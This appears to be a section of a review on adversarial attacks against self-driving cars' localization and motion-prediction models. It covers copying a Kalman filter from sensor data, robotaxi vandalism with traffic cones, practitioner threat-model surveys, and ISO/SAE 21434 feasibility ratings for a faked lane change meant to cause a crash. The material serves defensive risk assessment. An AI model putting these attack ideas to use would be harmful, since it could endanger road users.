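Zhang, Shen and colleagues tested how much an observer's position matters, though for localization rather than prediction. They targeted a Kalman filter, a standard formula that combines sensor readings according to how noisy each one is. The formula is public, and only the noise settings are secret. They used known properties of the sensors to reduce these settings to 13 unknown numbers. The attacker adjusts these numbers until a copy of the filter behaves like the original.

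They used recorded sensor data from Korean roads and two filters, one that they had built from a published description and one from Apollo 2.5. About 25 seconds of driving were enough to train each copy. The table shows the range of typical differences between the positions that the copy and the original computed:

| Attacker | What the attacker records | Published filter | Apollo's filter |
|---|---|---|---|
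| Inside the car, with access to its wiring | The filter's inputs and outputs | 0.03–0.09 m | 0.37–1.18 m |
| Inside the car, without the filter's output | Sensor readings and driving commands | 0.01–0.04 m | 0.62–1.26 m |
| In a car behind | Noisy estimates of the readings and commands | 0.58–5.67 m | 1.26–3.07 m |

The true settings were known for the published filter, and the attackers inside the car recovered them to within about 1%. The estimates from the attacker following the car were off by four to six times the true values. The researchers simulated this pursuit by adding random noise to the recorded data rather than following a car.

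Apollo's own error was about 5 cm, and the follower's copy did not match that accuracy. Zhang, Shen and colleagues consider the copy's errors acceptable because they are similar to those of academic filters, whose errors they put at 1.17 and 1.91 m. But an attacker can use an academic filter without following anyone.

A motion predictor would be harder to copy from outside, because a neural network has far more than 13 parameters and its forecasts affect the car's movement less directly than the car's estimate of its own position does. The attackers inside the car are a better guide to what is feasible. Someone who owns the same model of car and can record the predictor's inputs and outputs could train a close substitute without decrypting the weights.

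### How people actually stop robotaxis

Lou and colleagues suggest three motives for attacking a predictor: to hurt a particular person, damage a rival company's reputation or cause traffic jams. People already stop self-driving cars on purpose, and in the recent cases they didn't need to know anything about any model.

In Denver, a man has repeatedly pulled his Toyota Corolla in front of robotaxis run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, boxed them in with traffic cones and thrown eggs at them. Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, explains that the cones trap the cars because the cars treat them as marking areas they mustn't enter. Waymo put the total cost at about $2,000. In late November 2026, the district attorney's office wasn't pressing charges because it saw no damage and therefore no crime. Stumpf reported on 3 December,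 in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*, that police attributed about 30 eggings to the man since Waymo's service began there in September.

The cone trick exploits a fixed, sensible rule about how a car should behave. Neither a more robust predictor nor better protection of the parameters would prevent it. It works every time the car follows the rule, and it doesn't require precise driving.

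Other attacks are cruder. Tangermann lists robotaxis that people have set on fire, covered in graffiti or left with slashed tyres. In July 2026, police in Los Angeles arrested a man for allegedly attacking a Waymo in East Hollywood (*LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo*, 2026). The same month, *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) described a case of vandalism that left a passenger helpless inside the car. These incidents fit the argument that attackers choose the easiest means, at least when they don't mind being seen. They are weaker evidence about attackers who want to cause a crash and avoid blame, because eggs and cones are no use for that.

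### What a lack of reports can show

None of these incidents involved misleading a motion predictor, but news reports are a poor way to look for such attacks. Reporters will cover a burning car or a man with cones, but usually not a car that brakes for no visible reason, and such braking has many innocent explanations. Popa (2026) reported in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that Waymo's cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco over the Fourth of July weekend in 2026, with no attacker involved. Recognising an attack on the predictor would require comparing the car's logged forecasts with what the other vehicle did, and usually only the operator has those logs.

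Incident collections may not count a weakness as an incident, even when researchers have demonstrated it on a real car. The AI Incident Database, a public record of harm linked to AI, once listed Keen Lab's work on Tesla as *Incident 159*. According to a note on the entry, the editors later downgraded it to an "issue" because it didn't meet their criteria, which is reasonable for a record of harm.

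Some arithmetic shows how much depends on detection. Stumpf gives Waymo's total as more than 270 million driverless miles, growing by 4 million a week. Suppose that the company had checked all of its logs and found no attack on a predictor. If attacks happened at random at a rate of $\lambda$ per mile, and the company recognised a share $d$ of them, the chance of finding none in $N$ miles would be $e^{-\lambda d N}$. This falls below 5% once

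$$\lambda > \frac{3}{dN}.$$

If the company recognised every attack ($d=1$), it could rule out a rate above one attack per 90 million miles with 95% confidence. If it recognised only one attack in a hundred, the limit would be one per 900,000 miles, which would still allow more than four attacks a week at the present mileage.

Even a reliable count of zero attacks would cover only a period when attackers may not have had a production predictor to work with. If someone published one, preparing an attack would take much less work, and every car running that model would be exposed at the same time. Waymo's past mileage can't be used to estimate how many people would then try.

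## Surveys of practitioners and the rules of automotive security

Researchers who attack motion predictors usually start by assuming an attacker with full knowledge, while people who defend commercial systems more often start by asking which attacks are likely and what they would cost. Surveys and case studies support the defenders' approach for most companies, but carmakers differ from most companies because they give every customer a copy of their prediction model.

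### How attackers beat web services

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, some of whom worked at Meta and security companies, looked for signs that criminals use attack methods from research papers. They searched the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports, and found two for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

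They then studied a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about 9,174 pages. Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 of these until they had found 100 that an attacker might have altered to mislead the model. The tricks were simple, such as restyling the company's name (25 pages), blurring its logo (23) or cropping the picture (20). Phishers have used similar tricks against text-recognition software for decades.

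This is good evidence that simple tricks are common, but weaker evidence that nobody computes gradients. A page that fooled the detector completely would not have been among those it was uncertain about, and researchers who choose pages by eye will miss changes too small to see. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that the question of whether real attackers compute gradients is open, writing on a conference slide, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

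Their other case studies concern the effort an attack takes. Facebook's defence against spam has four layers, which check for automated behaviour, fake or stolen accounts, unusual activity and forbidden content. A spammer has to pass all four and usually can't tell which one blocked a post. The first layer would probably detect the thousands of rapid queries that many black-box attacks make.

In a 2021 competition, contestants altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors. Four teams succeeded with every page. The winning team of two used only 320 queries but submitted its final answer on day 42, while a contestant working alone used 608 queries and finished on day 12. Query counts are therefore a poor measure of effort. This is also true in motion prediction, where a program can make 1,000 queries overnight but the attacker may need weeks to learn to drive the resulting path.

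Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences. Only 20% tested a real system, and 27% didn't mention economics. The papers also defined attackers inconsistently. One paper's "gray-box" attacker knew as much as another's "white-box" attacker. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend dropping these terms and describing the attacker's knowledge of each component as perfect, limited or zero.

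### What carries over to cars

Gilmer and colleagues' economic argument that attackers prefer easy attacks applies well to motion prediction, since people who want to stop a robotaxi use cones. The point about layers also applies, because Apollo's rule for slow objects would probably defeat the parked-car attack before the predictor ran.

Apruzzese and colleagues also cite an experiment on real cars. Nassi and colleagues guessed that designers tune driving systems to react strongly to human silhouettes, and showed that cars stopped for a "phantom" figure with no depth. The cars reacted as their designers intended, and the attackers didn't need access to the systems' parameters.

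The evidence on how often attacks happen applies less well to motion prediction. A phisher can send thousands of pages from another country, earn money from a few and see which ones get blocked. Someone attacking a motion predictor has to turn up in a car with a number plate and gets one attempt at each encounter. There are therefore probably far fewer attackers, but a few attacks would be hard to find in the data, and each one could injure somebody. A car also has nothing like Facebook's first layer to stop an owner from querying its computer in a garage.

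*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on software that detects network intrusions, reaches the same conclusion as the phishing study. It argues that real attackers can't see a deployed model's gradients, that outsiders can't query the model, and that its inputs depend on one another too closely to be changed freely. The first two points apply to a driver next to a robotaxi. The third applies only partly. Physical limits also tie a car's positions together, but AdvDO still caused large errors with drivable paths.

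Real attackers may find the same inputs without computing a gradient. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best. Particle swarms work in a similar way and did about as much harm to motion predictors as PGD, which uses gradients.

### Who can reach a company's model

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 271 people who work with AI in industry what outsiders could access. Just over half had models in production. The table omits participants who gave neither answer.

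| What a third party could do | Possible | Not possible |
|---|---|---|
| See the training data | 6.6% | 71.6% |
| Access the model itself | 7.7% | 75.5% |
| Submit inputs | 39.5% | 48.1% |
| See the outputs | 49.1% | 37.0% |

A white-box attack on a finished model requires access to the model and the ability to submit inputs. Only 4.1% of participants, or about 11 people, reported both. If access to the model is not required, the figure rises to 34.6%. Grosse and colleagues conclude that the threat models used in research do occur in practice but are often too generous to the attacker.

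Black-box research can also assume too much access. Of the 11 black-box attacks compared, eight needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of participants set a limit in that range. Far more allowed no queries (36.5%), fewer than 100 (about 16%) or an unlimited number (about 16%). The particle swarm attack and DTP-Attack, which use around 1,000 queries per scene, would need a system with a high query limit or no limit. A limit of 99 queries would still allow 11 gradient estimates on nuScenes, at nine queries each.

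Another 7.4% let outsiders submit inputs but not see the outputs or anything else. This is the closest match to the access a driver has in ordinary traffic. For such cases, Grosse and colleagues want more research on how attacks transfer between models when the attacker knows neither the model nor its data. Motion-prediction researchers have mostly tested transfer between models trained on the same recordings.

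The survey can't show how common these conditions are in the car industry. About 25 participants worked for carmakers or their suppliers, so if 4.1% of them also met the white-box conditions, that would be one person. Grosse and colleagues don't report this group's answers separately.

The survey's definition of a third party is a bigger problem, because it excluded a company's clients as well as its employees. Someone who buys a car is a client, so the 4.1% may leave out the people best placed to take the car's computer apart. The answers also cover only the access that practitioners know about, so an engineer could truthfully have reported no outside access while a laboratory elsewhere was extracting the software. Grosse and colleagues warn that the real threat may be higher.

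### When a robust model is worth the cost

Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, first released in 2023 and published in a revised version in 2025, argue that most companies should spend their money elsewhere. They compare an ordinary model of accuracy $A$ with a robust one that is less accurate by $z$. A fraction $p$ of inputs are attacks, all of which fool the ordinary model. If a mistake under attack costs $k$ times as much as an ordinary one, their equation for equal total cost gives

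$$z=\frac{k\,p\,A}{1-p+k\,p}.$$

In their example, the ordinary model is 95% accurate, 1% of inputs are attacks and all mistakes are equally harmful. The robust model is worth having only if it is at least 94.05% accurate. With one attack per million inputs, it could be only about 0.0001 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary model. If mistakes under attack were also 10,000 times as harmful, it could be about 0.94 points less accurate. As with the break-even formula for forecasting errors, the answer depends mostly on two numbers that nobody has measured for cars: the share of inputs that are attacks and the relative harm of mistakes under attack.

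Raff and colleagues also say that training a robust model can easily take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary training. This seems too pessimistic for motion prediction, where adversarial training with two gradient steps per batch should take roughly three times as much.

They rate white-box attacks on finished models as impractical for the average company, because someone with that much access probably has an easier way to do harm. A person who could secretly alter a medical scan to change a diagnosis, for instance, could more easily alter the patient's record. They rate black-box and grey-box attacks as realistic, but think companies can often reduce the risk by restricting access, adding hand-written rules or retraining every few months. They cite a study in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for white-box attackers.

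However, Raff and colleagues make an exception for models that a company ships to its users, who can take them apart. Their example is Cylance, an antivirus program that anyone could install. Outsiders worked out which pieces of text made the program rate a file as safe and added them to malicious files. Raff and colleagues consider robust machine learning one of the few workable remedies. A predictor in a customer's car is in much the same position. A robotaxi company that keeps its vehicles has more control, although the cars still operate on public streets.

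Raff and colleagues also don't expect today's easiest attacks to remain the easiest. If a company improves only its ordinary security, they write, adversarial attacks will "eventually become the lowest-effort attack vector". For example, operators may learn to deal with cones, and some of the people who used them may look for another method. A single expert could also publish a tool that anyone can run. Raff and colleagues add that machine learning may automate the search for weaknesses, which would make the need for expertise a weaker barrier. The phishing study therefore describes what attackers found worthwhile in 2022, and they may use other methods later.

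### Is a self-driving car an online service?

In their 2025 review of driving perception, Yan and Yin ask for more research on black-box attacks against motion prediction, arguing that "most automated driving systems are black-box MLaaS systems". MLaaS, or machine learning as a service, refers to models that companies rent out over the internet.

That description doesn't fit a car that has to keep driving when it loses its connection. A predictor normally runs on the car's own computer, and other drivers have no account they could use to query it. Yan and Yin cite no evidence that most driving systems are online services. Later in the review, they write that driving algorithms need to run on specific chips, and they call for research on the robustness of models compressed to fit such hardware.

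The mistake affects which black-box attacks deserve attention. A passing driver receives neither numerical scores nor yes/no answers from a car's model, yet Yan and Yin consider attacks based on yes/no answers suitable for intelligent vehicles because online services often hide their scores. Their request for more black-box research is still reasonable, because most outsiders lack the model's parameters. The most useful experiments would give the attacker either a substitute model trained on different data, with no feedback from the target, or a car's computer to query in private.

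### Access categories in NIST's taxonomy

NIST's 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning separates what attackers know from what they can do. It classes their knowledge as white-box, black-box or grey-box. Their capabilities include control over the training data, the model, its source code or the inputs it receives in use, and the ability to query the model.

For motion prediction, separating an attacker's knowledge from their capabilities is more useful than the white-box, grey-box and black-box labels alone. The driver in Zhang and colleagues' scenario controls only one car's path, which is part of the predictor's input, and can't make queries on the road. Giving the driver the predictor's parameters changes the knowledge category from black-box to white-box or grey-box, but not the driver's capabilities, because the car still can't jump sideways.

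NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical, since they need only the interface that ordinary users have. But its categories don't measure how hard it would be to obtain the model parameters from a particular car, so a company that wants to compare threats needs a scale for that difficulty.

### Rating the difficulty of an attack

ISO/SAE 21434, the 2021 international standard for vehicle cybersecurity, provides such a scale. An analyst first describes the possible damage and rates its impact as severe, major, moderate or negligible. The analyst then traces the steps by which an attacker could cause that damage and rates their feasibility from high to very low. Impact and feasibility together give a risk value from 1 to 5.

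One of the standard's methods for rating feasibility adds up points for five factors: the time needed, the attacker's expertise, knowledge of the system, the window of opportunity and the equipment. More points mean a harder attack. The knowledge factor explicitly accounts for secrecy. In the standard's example scheme, public information scores 0 and information known to only a few people scores 11.

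UN Regulation 155, in force since 2021, makes cybersecurity a condition of approval for new vehicle types in the countries that apply it, including EU members. Manufacturers have to assess risks, test their protections, watch for attacks and report to the authorities at least once a year. Many use ISO/SAE 21434 to show that they do so. The regulation doesn't cover the robotaxis in Denver, because the United States doesn't apply it.

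The regulation's list of threats doesn't name motion prediction, but it includes stealing software from a vehicle and manipulating what a sensor measures, such as by holding a magnet near a gearbox sensor. Cardboard beside a parked car could plausibly count as sensor manipulation. A car that merely drives along an unusual path is harder to classify, but manufacturers also have to consider relevant risks that aren't on the list.

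### A worked rating

Suppose an attacker wants to drive next to a self-driving car and fake a lane change, so that the car brakes hard and the vehicle behind hits it. The points below follow the example scheme in an annex to ISO/SAE 21434, in which up to 13 points means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low and 25 or more very low. The level for each factor is illustrative and doesn't describe any real car.

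| Factor | Extract secret parameters | Use published parameters | Use a substitute model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to 6 months: 17 | Up to 1 month: 4 | Up to 1 month: 4 |
| Expertise | Several experts: 8 | One expert: 6 | One expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the system | Confidential: 7 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Moderate: 4 | Moderate: 4 | Moderate: 4 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 4 | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
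| **Total** | **40** | **14** | **14** |
| **Feasibility** | **Very low** | **Medium** | **Medium** |

Publishing the parameters removes 26 points and raises the feasibility from very low to medium. The very low rating would hold even if the guess about time were wrong and extraction took less than a month, since the total would still be 27. The medium rating is close to a boundary, and an analyst who rated the window of opportunity as easy (1 point) instead of moderate would get a total of 11, which means high feasibility.

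The last column shows why secret parameters may not help much. An attacker will choose the easiest route, and using a substitute trained on public recordings takes no more effort than using the published model. But the points measure effort, not the chance of success. Transfer has worked well against some predictors and poorly against others, so the analyst would need to test the actual predictor to decide whether the third column describes a real threat.

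Pulling in front of the victim and braking would score close to 0. If the analyst defines the damage as hard braking followed by a collision, feasibility is high whether or not the parameters are secret. Keeping them secret affects the rating only if the attacker also needs deniability, which this method does not provide.

### Using both approaches in a safety case

A feasibility rating estimates how much work an attack takes today, while a white-box test looks for the largest error an attack could cause. Giving points for secrecy conflicts with Kerckhoffs's principle only if the designer relies on the secret being kept.

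A manufacturer could use both in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough to drive on public roads. Suppose engineers run white-box and gradient-free attacks on the predictor and planner together, and find no collisions when another car deviates by up to 0.2 m but some when it deviates by up to 0.5 m. For the smaller deviations, the safety case depends only on how thorough the search was, so it doesn't need to assume anything about what attackers know.

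For the larger deviations, the engineers should first check whether random shifts of the same size also cause collisions. If they do, ordinary drivers will eventually cause such collisions too, and the manufacturer should fix the problem however unlikely an attack is. Yan and Yin connect adversarial testing with this kind of work, known as safety of the intended functionality, which deals with hazards in a system that is working as designed.

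If only calculated paths cause collisions, a feasibility rating can help the manufacturer decide how urgently to act. The manufacturer should work out the rating for both secret and public parameters, because a leak would make the parameters public for the whole fleet. If the risk with public parameters is unacceptable, the safety case needs a plan for the time it takes to train and check a new model. In the meantime, the cars could, for example, leave longer gaps or switch to a simpler predictor, such as the straight-line forecast, whose largest possible error engineers can calculate in advance.
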